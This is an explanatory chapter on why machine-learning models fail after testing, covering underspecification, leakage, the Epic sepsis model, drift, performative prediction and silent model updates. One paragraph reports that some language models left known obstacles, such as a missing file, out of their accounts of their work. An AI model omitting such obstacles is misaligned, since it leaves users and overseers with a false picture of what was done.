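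### Underspecification: equal test scores, different behaviour

Suppose nearly everyone in the lender's old records with a short time in the job applied online, and nearly everyone else applied at a branch. A model that relies on time in the job and a model that relies on the application channel will make almost the same predictions and get similar test scores. If people with a long time in the job start to apply online, the two models will make different predictions about them, and the lender can't use the old test scores to choose between the models.

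D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data but behave differently in use. Which model the developer gets may depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set the starting weights.

One of their examples is a standard epidemic model. Early on, infections grow in proportion to e^((*β* − *γ*)*t*), where *β* is the daily rate at which an infected person infects others, *γ* is the daily rate of recovery and *t* is the time in days. Data from the first weeks determine only the difference between the two rates, so values of 0.5 and 0.25 fit those weeks as well as 0.3 and 0.05. But the share of the population infected at the peak is 15% with the first pair and 53% with the second. Holding back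 some of the early days as a test set would not show which pair is right, because both predict those days equally well.

Large neural networks have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their accuracy was nearly identical on the ordinary test set but varied far more on blurred or pixelated versions of the images. Networks trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina also varied more in accuracy when the photographs came from a type of camera absent from the training data.

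A developer therefore needs further tests aimed at the changes likely to occur once the model is in use. The lender could set aside the few long-serving employees who applied online and compare the candidate models on them. It could also train the same model several times with different random numbers and examine the applicants on whom the versions disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since all the versions may have learned the same shortcut.

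### Leakage

Suppose the lender's archive records whether staff phoned the borrower about a late payment. Of 10,000 old loans, 1,000 ended in default, and staff phoned 900 of those borrowers. They also phoned 90 of the 9,000 who repaid. A model that predicts default whenever staff phoned the borrower gets only 190 cases wrong, an error rate of 1.9%.

When someone applies for a loan, no calls have been made yet. Among the old loans without a call, 100 of 9,010 ended in default, so the model gives every new applicant a 1.1% risk of default. The lender approves everyone, including all 1,000 who will default, and the error rate is 10%. Splitting the archive into training and test sets would not have revealed the fault, because both sets would have included the call records.

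To prevent this leakage, the lender can record when each piece of information became available and delete anything that arrived after the decision. The cut-off is harder to choose when a model makes predictions continuously and the people it is meant to warn are already responding to the same problem.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that makes software for patient records, released a model that gives every hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

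In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and at the alert threshold the model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%). It still raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients who developed sepsis. The alerts also added little to what clinicians knew, since the model flagged only 183 sepsis cases in which the patient had not received timely antibiotics.

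Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, point to several likely causes of the gap between the two sets of figures: limited generalisability, outcome labels that did not come from clinical criteria, and the use of antibiotics as an input. Unlike the lender's phone calls, the antibiotic order is available when the model calculates its score. But a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, and the alert is meant to prompt that suspicion. A model that relies on the order therefore raises the alarm after the doctor has acted.

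Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered across 77,582 hospital stays in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The AUC was 0.62 when they counted all scores up to when a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they left out the scores that came after clinicians had begun to respond. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also reported poor results in emergency departments at two county hospitals.

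*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model's daily alerts rose by 43% in the weeks after the hospitals cancelled planned operations, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker and severe COVID-19 can itself lead to sepsis. But staff had far more alerts to deal with while also coping with the pandemic. The next section covers such changes after deployment.

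Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses many decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. Wong and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time the results were in line with the company's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the test included only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

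The same score still meant different things at different health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The outcome itself is also in some doubt, because the study's definition of sepsis required orders for antibiotics and cultures, and an alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

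A missing input also limits the new version. In the first hour of care, its scores are unreliable for patients without a blood count, and Epic advises hospitals to disregard them. Depending on the health system, 10% to 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count. The study had to exclude these cases, so the reported AUCs cover only patients with the inputs the model needed.

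How researchers count a model's scores can also change how accurate it appears. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied the second version, without local adjustment, to 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. A common method uses one score per stay, which is the highest from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and the highest from the whole stay for everyone else. With this method, the AUC was 0.86 and there were about six false alerts for each true one. Patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, so they had little time to set off a false alert.

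When Tuttle and colleagues instead tested each hour whether a recent high score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Silencing the model for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do to spare staff repeated alerts, lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later correct ones. Hourly AUCs at the four other health systems were higher, at 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window, but those hospitals had adjusted the model to their own patients. To know how the model will perform on its wards, a hospital has to test it there with its own alert settings.

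### Why models give confident answers to unfamiliar cases

An ordinary prediction model has no output to show that an input is unlike anything in its training data. It applies its formula to whatever numbers it receives. Suppose that none of the lender's past borrowers spent more than 80% of income on debt payments, and that a clerk mistypes 30% as 300%. With the weight of 4 and the constant of −3, *z* is 9 and the predicted risk of default is 99.99%. If the clerk instead enters −100%, *z* is −7 and the predicted risk is 0.09%. Both predictions are far more extreme than any the model made in training, although no past case supports either of them.

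The formula causes this because *z* grows linearly as the input moves away from the training data, and a large positive or negative *z* gives a probability close to 1 or 0, respectively. The probability depends on how far a case lies from the boundary between the two outcomes, not on how far it lies from past cases. Many neural networks behave the same way. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* that a very common type of network assigns almost 100% confidence to some answer if an input moves far enough in nearly any direction.

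Other methods make less extreme errors, but they also give no warning. A decision tree puts the applicant at 300% in the same group as those at 80% and returns that group's default rate. A nearest-neighbour model bases its prediction on the closest cases, however distant they are. Calibration does not protect against these errors, because developers check it on cases that resemble the training data.

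The lender can add separate checks on the inputs. The simplest rejects values outside the range seen in training, which would catch both typing errors. It would miss an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years in the same job. Measuring how much an application differs from the most similar past cases can catch that too, but someone must decide how large a difference to allow and what happens to applicants who exceed it, for example whether a person should assess them.

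Language models that carry out tasks can at least report that something was missing, but they do not always do so. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's programming tool, substantially reduced the omissions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI is still investigating the causes.

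If a loan officer asks such a model to summarise an applicant's finances and the bank statements are missing from the folder, the summary may still look complete. Instructing the model to report gaps makes this less likely, but relies on the model to follow the instruction. A separate program with a list of the required documents can check that each one is there without relying on the model.

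## Model drift

A model can pass every test before deployment and become less accurate afterwards, because its weights stay fixed while the applicants, their outcomes or the link between the two change.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Let *x* stand for an applicant's inputs and *y* for the outcome. There are two ways to break down their distribution:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y*) × *P*(*x* | *y*)

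*P*(*x*) is how common each set of inputs is, and *P*(*y* | *x*) is how often people with those inputs default. *P*(*y*) is the overall share of applicants who default, and *P*(*x* | *y*) is how common each set of inputs is among defaulters, or among people who repay. The kind of drift depends on which factor changes:

- Covariate shift: *P*(*x*) changes while *P*(*y* | *x*) stays the same.
- Label shift: *P*(*y*) changes while *P*(*x* | *y*) stays the same.
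- Concept drift: *P*(*y* | *x*) changes.

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) points out that these changes often occur together. Their effects are easier to see one at a time. Before any drift, the lender declines 1,600 of its 10,000 applicants and makes 1,200 errors.

Suppose the self-employed share of applicants rises from 20% to 50%, and the model still gets 10% of salaried and 20% of self-employed applicants wrong. It now makes 500 errors on the 5,000 salaried applicants and 1,000 on the 5,000 self-employed, or 1,500 in total. This is covariate shift, because more applicants now belong to the group for which the model is less accurate, although no applicant is more likely to receive a wrong decision than before.

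In a case of label shift, the number of would-be defaulters doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 a month, while defaulters and good customers each still look the same on paper. Sensitivity stays at 70% and specificity at 90%, because sensitivity is measured only among defaulters and specificity only among good customers. The model declines 1,400 of the 2,000 would-be defaulters and 800 of the 8,000 good applicants, so declines rise to 2,200. Errors rise to 1,400, made up of the 600 defaulters it approves and the 800 good applicants it declines. Although the model hasn't changed, its precision rises from 44% to 64%.

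Label shift also makes the predicted probabilities too low. By Bayes' rule, an applicant's odds of default are the overall odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on *P*(*x* | *y*), which has not changed. The overall odds have risen from 1,000:9,000 to 2,000:8,000, so every applicant's odds are 2.25 times as high as before. Someone whose risk was 10% (odds of 1:9) now has a risk of 20% (odds of 1:4). If the old probabilities were calibrated, the break-even risk of 17% now corresponds to a score of about 8%. The lender can correct for pure label shift by lowering its threshold if it knows the new default rate.

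Under concept drift, the same kinds of people apply and 1,000 of them would still default, but different kinds of applicants now default. A rise in mortgage rates, for example, might make large mortgages riskier relative to irregular incomes. The model's scores don't change, so it still declines 1,600 applicants, but only 500 of them would now default instead of 700. It wrongly declines 1,100 people and approves 500 who default, for a total of 1,600 errors.

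| | Declined | Errors | Where the lender can see the change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any drift | 1,600 | 1,200 | |
| Covariate shift | Depends on the new applicants' scores | 1,500 | Application forms |
| Label shift | 2,200 | 1,400 | Number of declines |
| Concept drift | 1,600 | 1,600 | Defaults on approved loans |

Concept drift is the hardest of these to notice because the forms and decisions look the same as before. The only sign is that the share of approved loans that go bad rises from 3.6% to 6.0%, which the lender discovers months later. The lender also declines 200 more good customers than before without ever finding out.

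A higher default rate can come from a change in *P*(*y* | *x*) rather than label shift, as when a recession makes people with the same income, debts and job history default twice as often. The application forms look the same, so the model still declines 1,600 people, and a lender watching only the number of declines would not detect the change.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Sudden drift follows an event such as a lockdown or a new law, as when Epic sepsis alerts jumped after hospitals cancelled planned operations. Gradual drift builds up over months or years. Inflation, for example, slowly reduces the spare money that an income of 30,000 leaves, so the link between income and default weakens, even if the model's other inputs remain as predictive as before.

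Gradual drift is harder to tell apart from chance than sudden drift. Even if the lender could count every error, a monthly total of about 1,200 would typically vary by about 32 in either direction. A sudden increase of 300, to 1,500, is more than nine times that variation and would be obvious within a month. If errors instead rose by ten a month, they would take 30 months to reach 1,500, and for the first three months the increase would be smaller than the ordinary variation.

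Recurring drift often follows the seasons. December's loan applicants may resemble those of the previous December more than those of November. A lender can prepare for this by training its model on several full years of data and including the month as an input. A model trained only on the latest few months would be fitted to the previous season's applicants.

### Drift that the system causes

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank may charge a customer a higher interest rate because their predicted risk of default is high. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so the prediction makes default more likely.

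Suppose a group of the lender's applicants has a 12% risk of default at the standard interest rate. The lender then starts raising the rate in line with predicted risk, and the higher rate adds a quarter of a percentage point to the true risk for each point of predicted risk. A model trained on the earlier loans predicts 12%, so the true risk becomes 12 + 0.25 × 12, or 15%. The lender sees more defaults than predicted and retrains the model. The new model predicts 15%, which raises the true risk to 15.75%. Further rounds of retraining raise it to 15.94% and then 15.98%, and it settles at 16%, where the prediction matches the outcome.

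Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use gives the same model. They proved that retraining converges to such a model when *ε* < *γ*/*β*, where *ε* is how far the distribution moves when the weights change, *γ* is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and *β* is how strongly the slope of the loss depends on the data. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. In the lender's case this factor is 0.25, so the gap to 16% shrinks from 4 points to 1, then to 0.25. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points to the true risk, the predictions would rise with every round until they reached 100%.

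The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered that at least one forecast will still come true after publication, as long as the outcome responds to forecasts without sudden jumps. The lender's 16% is a forecast of this kind.

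An accurate forecast can still be a bad one to act on. At 16%, the lender's model is perfectly calibrated, yet a quarter of the defaults happen only because of the higher interest rate. The lender cannot see this in its records, because the recorded default rate matches the prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate predictions of social events are always possible, however the predictions influence the outcomes, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

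Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce a model's error. Learning fits the model better to people as they are, while steering changes people's behaviour to make it easier to predict. At the stable point, the expected squared error of the lender's model is 0.16 × 0.84, or 0.134. A model that predicted a 0% risk for everyone in the group would keep them all on the standard rate. Their true risk would be 12%, so the expected squared error would be 0.12, which is lower even though the prediction is wrong.

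Steering helps the borrowers in this case, but it can also harm them. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with two groups in which the most accurate model exaggerates the difference between them. The exaggerated predictions push the groups' outcomes further apart, and more extreme outcomes are easier to predict. A lender that judged models only by their accuracy after deployment could therefore favor one that causes risky borrowers to default.

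Applicants also respond to a model by changing what they put on the form. Perdomo and colleagues simulated this with real credit records and assumed responses. Each simulated applicant altered inputs such as the number of open credit lines to get a better score, without becoming more likely to repay. The model stabilized after a few rounds of retraining when such changes were difficult for applicants, but not when they were easy. The simulation did not test how real applicants would respond.

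Some predictions prompt actions that make them wrong. If a navigation service reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up. A hospital alert that leads to effective early treatment may look like a false alarm afterwards. A model retrained on such records would learn to rate similar patients as low risk.

### When the provider changes the model

Drift can also start with a change in a model rather than in the world, for example when a provider updates a language model it hosts. A lender might use such a model to summarize bank statements and use the summaries as inputs to a credit model. After an update, the same statements can produce different summaries, and the credit model then receives inputs unlike those in its training data.

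The name a customer uses to request a model may not always refer to the same model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine providers. One name, "deepseek-chat", covered ten documented releases over nineteen months. All nine providers also offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently refers to.

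In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers for more than four months to find out how often they changed. Every hour, they sent each model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to the most likely first pieces of a reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model has not changed, so the researchers flagged only shifts that were large both in absolute terms and compared with the model's usual fluctuations.

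The study found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per model per year of monitoring. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and none affected the 19 models hosted by OpenAI. The company that hosts an open-weight model can alter the software, hardware or numerical precision, so the model's answers can change even if its weights do not. The method detects changes but does not show whether the answers became better or worse.

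*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports tests of how chatbots behave in long conversations, including whether they flatter users or push back. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In October, tests under the same model name showed roughly the reverse. The August figures came from an earlier benchmark, so differences in testing could have contributed. However, ChatGPT-4o's results were similar in both months, which suggests that the test itself had not changed much.

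A dated model name is supposed to guarantee a fixed version. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested this by asking the same dated version of GPT-4.1 to make investment decisions in September 2025 and again in September 2026. The model read a start-up's pitch and decided how much to invest. The fictional founders differed only in name, gender and university. Both rounds used 5,400 requests with the same wording.

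In both years, founders from elite universities received more money, but the average difference fell from €16,950 to €12,966. An advantage for founders with French names disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured differed significantly between the two years (*p* = 0.005), although no single change was significant under the strictest analysis. A repeat test five weeks after the second round detected no change. The cause is unknown. The provider might have replaced the model or changed the surrounding software or default settings. Facchini's 2025 records did not include the provider's statement of which version had answered.

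A repeat test of this kind matters because language models often answer the same question differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an early comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which found large changes on several tasks. In that comparison, the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. If 5% of the lender's summaries changed from one month to the next, that alone would be weak evidence of an update.

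Providers also retire models. Of the four models that Facchini tested in 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. DeepSeek's replacement model still favoured founders from elite universities. Their advantage over other founders in how often the model funded them grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, while their advantage in the amount among funded founders fell from €30,435 to €9,403. Someone who relied on the old test and checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

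### How much accuracy models lose over time

Holzinger and Colletti measured the loss on three collections of dated records. For each period, they trained models on all the records up to that point and tested them on that period and all later ones, which shows what happens to a model that nobody updates. They then averaged the loss over all the training dates.

One dataset for classifying students as male or female contains 37,921 portraits from American high-school yearbooks between 1905 and 2013. A large convolutional network, which builds its predictions from small local patterns in an image, averaged 92.7% accuracy on portraits from the period it was trained on, but 79.0% on those from later periods. The accuracy of a small network without this built-in focus on local patterns fell less, from 69% to 62%.

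Holzinger and Colletti conclude that models that fit their training period most closely tend to lose accuracy fastest, because they rely on details such as hairstyles that soon go out of fashion. They compare this to overfitting, but across time instead of samples. The more accurate model still did better on later portraits, by 79% to 62%. A small drop in accuracy is therefore a poor reason to choose a model, since accuracy that starts low has little room to fall.

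The results for text varied more with the task. Models predicted star ratings from the wording of 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023. A network that reads words in sequence got worse by the most, with an 18% higher squared error on later reviews. The error rose only about 5% for another model, which used a language model called DeBERTa-v3 without retraining it.

Most models lost only about 3 points from a starting AUC of 97 to 98 when sorting scientific papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subjects. DeBERTa-v3, the steadiest model on the reviews, lost 6.5 points on the papers. No type of model seems to be steady in general.

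Performance loss depends on more than a model's age. A convolutional network trained on portraits up to 1944 scored 98.8% on portraits from that year but averaged 81.4% on later ones. But of the 21 models trained up to 1978, 18 did better on later portraits than on those from 1978. Of the 21 trained up to 2012, 19 did better on portraits from 2013, the only later year available, than on those from 2012.

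The averages also include models trained on very little data. Those trained only on the portraits from 1905 scored 45% to 51% on later years, no better than guessing. Such models also account for the longest gaps between training and testing, because only a model with a very early cut-off can be tested on portraits taken a century later. Part of the apparent effect of a long gap therefore comes from too little training data.

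Language models lose accuracy as the news changes. *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) compared a model trained in January 2012 with one updated every month. On later news, the old model's perplexity was 30% higher. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so a rise from 10 to 13, for example, means the typical probability of the correct next word falls from 1/10 to 1/13. This is a clear loss, but it does not mean the model gives 30% more wrong answers.

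Madaan and colleagues also tried to anticipate the changes by taking the weights from successive versions of a model and either averaging them or extending their recent trend. Across tasks that included news, scientific papers, satellite images and the yearbook portraits, none of the methods consistently did better than using the latest version. Without new data or reliable assumptions about how the world changes, past versions of a model are little help in predicting what the next one should look like.

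### Harder data or an outdated model

A model's accuracy can fall because the model is out of date or because the new cases are harder to predict, in which case a model trained on them would also be less accurate. In *Tracking Adaptation Time*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) separate the two explanations by dividing the old model's accuracy on later data by the accuracy of models trained on those later periods. A ratio of 100% means that newer training data would not have helped.

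They applied this to the yearbook portraits from 1930 onwards. Around 1970, one model was 99% accurate on its own period but only 77% accurate on the following years. That was still about 90% of the accuracy of newly trained models, which implies that those would have reached only about 86%. Of the 22-point fall, roughly 13 points would have occurred even with up-to-date models, and 9 came from using an old one. Iovine and colleagues suggest that male and female students had begun to look more alike in the portraits. This may also explain why models trained up to 1978 did better later, if the portraits of the late 1970s were unusually hard to classify.

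Over the whole period, the ratio averaged 96% to 98% for all seven training methods. An ordinarily trained network lost about 3 points of accuracy, far less than the 14 points that Holzinger and Colletti found for their large convolutional network on the same collection. Much of the difference is probably because Iovine and colleagues averaged over a limited number of following years, whereas Holzinger and Colletti included every later year up to 2013. A model's loss of accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the length of time it covers.

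Harder data cannot explain every fall in performance. Iovine and colleagues also tested models that identify land use from satellite images. The ratio there was between 63% and 80% for five of the six methods, so newer training data would have made a large difference. The ratio also depends on how good the newer models are. If they were trained on too little data, for instance, the old model would look more up to date than it is.

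After the rise in self-employed applicants, the lender's model makes 1,500 errors, an accuracy of 85%. Whether retraining would help depends on the cause. If the application form collects too little information about self-employed people's finances, a retrained model would also make about 1,500 errors, and the lender would need better inputs. If the model did poorly on self-employed applicants because the training data included few of them, retraining might cut their error rate from 20% to 14%. Total errors would then fall back to 1,200, and the ratio of the old model's accuracy to the retrained model's would be 85/88, or 97%. The lender can calculate this ratio only after it has the outcomes of the newer loans and has trained a second model on them.

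### FICO's fraud scores in the pandemic

FICO, a US credit-scoring company, also sells software that scores card payments for fraud from 1 to 999. According to *When the AI goes haywire, bring on the humans*, a Reuters report published by Prothom Alo, the scores of many legitimate payments rose early in the COVID-19 pandemic because customers moved their shopping online, where fraud had historically been more common than in shops. Acting on those scores would have meant refusing millions of legitimate purchases. All the figures come from FICO.

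This was concept drift as well as covariate shift, because the link between the input and the outcome had also changed. Many of the new online shoppers were ordinary customers who would otherwise have gone to a shop, so the share of online payments that were fraudulent probably fell. If that share had stayed the same, the higher scores would have been correct.

Automatic alarms alerted the about 20 analysts watching FICO's systems to the surge in online payments. The company decided habits were changing too fast to rebuild the model. Instead, it advised its US clients to review and reject only payments that scored above 900, up from 850. FICO said this spared clients from reviewing 67% of the legitimate payments above the old threshold.

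FICO also said that in the first six months of the pandemic its clients detected 25% more of all US fraud than expected, and 60% more in the UK. The report does not explain how FICO worked out what to expect, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the new threshold. A higher threshold on its own can only reduce the number of payments clients check, so it could have helped them find more fraud only by giving staff more time for the most suspicious cases.

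### Zillow's home purchases

Zillow, a US property website, bought homes to resell and used an algorithm to forecast their prices. In November 2021 it announced a $304 million write-down on homes it had bought for more than their resale value, and left the home-resale business. According to Prothom Alo, the company said the algorithm could not keep up with rapid and unprecedented swings in the market.

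If so, this was sudden concept drift, in which the same kind of house began to sell for a different price than the algorithm's past data implied. But how much of the loss the model caused is disputed. The company also had to decide how much to offer, how many homes to buy and how much room to leave for error, and it is impossible to tell from the size of the write-down how much each of these decisions contributed.

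A buyer can lose money with forecasts that are right on average. Suppose half of a company's home price forecasts are $20,000 too high, half are $20,000 too low, and the company offers each owner the forecast price. Owners who know what their homes are worth accept the high offers and refuse the low ones. The average forecast error is zero, but the company overpays by $20,000 for every home it buys. It could avoid this by offering well below the forecast, though it would then buy fewer homes.

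## Systems that run as programmed and still decide wrongly

In the drift examples, the lender's software did what its programmers intended. It read each form, applied the weights and returned a score, even in the month when it got 1,600 of 10,000 applications wrong. Ordinary software checks would not have revealed the problem, because they test whether a program does what it was specified to do.

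### The argument from specifications

The argument that such checks miss wrong decisions has four steps:

1. Software is correct if it meets its specification.
2. The specification of a learned model is to keep the average error low on a sample of cases.
3. A wrong answer in one case therefore breaks no specification.
4. Crash reports, uptime figures and unit tests look for breaches of a specification, so they do not reveal wrong answers.

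If tax software computes even one wrong result from valid inputs, it has a bug. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) point out in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that a computed tax return is either right or wrong, and that nobody would accept a program that got only 98% of returns right.

A lender cannot specify in advance exactly which loan applicants will default. If it could, it would not need to learn from past cases. Instead, it accepts a model because the test error is low enough, in this case 12%. When the model later declines an applicant who would have repaid, that decision is one of the roughly 1,200 errors a month that the lender agreed to tolerate.

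A crash report records that a program stopped, and uptime is the share of time it was available. A unit test runs a small part of the program on an input whose correct output the programmer knows. For the simple logistic model, a test might check that an applicant who spends 30% of income on debt payments gets a predicted risk of 14%. The test would pass whether 14% or 40% of such applicants go on to default.

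*A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (2023) combines 50 studies covering more than 4,700 practitioners. In 19 of the studies, practitioners found models hard to test and debug because the models lacked specifications. They also reported that models fail by giving wrong answers rather than by crashing.

The third step is too strong, because developers can specify some properties of individual answers. The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* gives the example that if two customers differ only in income, the one who earns more should never get a lower credit limit. A developer can test this rule on thousands of invented customers without knowing whether any of them would repay, and one pair is enough to show a violation. But a model can satisfy every rule of this kind and still decline 900 good applicants a month.

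### Putting an accuracy floor in the specification

A more serious objection is that a specification can include accuracy on live cases. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses an international standard under which a system fails if it cannot perform "within specified limits", even if it keeps running. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, similarly defines a bug as any imperfection that causes a mismatch between existing and required conditions. If the lender required an error rate of at most 13% every month, all three kinds of drift in the earlier examples would breach the specification, with error rates of 15%, 14% and 16%.

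The objection is right about drift, but an accuracy floor applies to a batch of decisions rather than to each one. The lender meets its floor in a month with 1,200 errors, so none of the people who received a wrong decision can point to a breach.

To enforce the floor, the lender needs outcomes, which it gets late for approved loans and never for declined applicants. It could estimate the missing outcomes by approving a random 100 of the 1,600 applicants the model declines. About 44 of them would default. If each default loses five units and each good loan earns one, the experiment would cost about 160 units a month, and the estimated default rate would still have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

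Some decisions have no correct answer to compare a system's output with. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) gives the example of deciding whether a social media post is offensive. A system that scores well on such a task may only be reproducing the average opinion of the people who labelled the data.

The lender also needs to check enough cases. If it checks 500 decisions a month and the true error rate is still 12%, chance alone will push the measured rate above 13% in more than one month in five. And it has to choose the right measure. In the label shift example, sensitivity and specificity would have stayed above their required minimums while total errors rose by 200.

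Finally, someone has to set the limit and decide what happens after a breach. According to *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components*, practitioners struggle to define accuracy thresholds and often do not test models in production. A lender that sets a minimum accuracy but never collects outcomes cannot tell when its model falls below that minimum.

### Four sources of a wrong decision

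A wrong decision can have several causes, and the remedy for one may do nothing about another.

| Source | Example at the lender | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding or infrastructure fault | The program reads monthly income as annual income | Rescore applications whose correct scores are known |
| Model error | A good applicant resembles past defaulters | Compare predictions with outcomes |
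| Wrong target or rule | The model predicts late payments, but the lender loses money only on defaults | Compare the target with the purpose |
| Use outside the intended purpose | Staff use a personal-loan model for business loans | Compare the cases with those the developers had in mind |

Coding faults can affect scores without stopping the program, as happened with a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

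*Turning Lemons into Reflux*, a collection of failures compiled by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes a system for allocating healthcare that had the wrong target. It offered more care to white patients than to equally sick black patients because it had learned from past spending, and health services had spent less on black patients with the same needs. More data of the same kind would have made it better at predicting spending, but not at finding the sickest patients.

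Another of MITRE's cases had more than one cause. A computer system in Michigan, with an error rate as high as 93%, wrongly accused 40,000 residents of fraud. One cause was an infrastructure fault that kept the system from converting some data from older systems. Another was a bad rule that let it issue accusations when it lacked information it needed. If only the conversion had been repaired, that rule would still have applied to anyone whose records were missing for another reason.

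The line between model error and use outside the intended purpose can also be unclear. In 2016 a Tesla in Autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives the crash as an example of a system operating outside the conditions its designers expected. It also notes that such obstacles were underrepresented in the training data, which would make the failure a model error if the car was supposed to handle them. The classification therefore depends on how precisely the manufacturer had stated the intended conditions.

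### Infrastructure faults that looked like a worse model

*Robust AI*, a textbook chapter, contrasts traditional software, which often fails loudly, with machine learning systems, which often fail silently. But infrastructure faults can also be silent. In one of the chapter's examples, a fault at Facebook occasionally reported a size of zero for valid files, and entries went missing from a database.

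In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, began complaining that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the model. The first bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. From 5 August it affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. After a routine change to how traffic was spread across servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.

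Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got a string of poor answers while others noticed nothing. During this period, about 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The second bug sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. The third could exclude the most probable next word.

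Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company also concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred.

A lender can tell software and infrastructure faults from model error more easily than the operator of a language model can, because a credit model should always give the same application the same score. The lender can store a few hundred applications with their original scores and rescore them every night. A changed score indicates a fault in the software or infrastructure. If the scores stay the same while the default rate rises, the cause is probably drift. A language model's answers vary by chance, so the same check requires many answers to each prompt.

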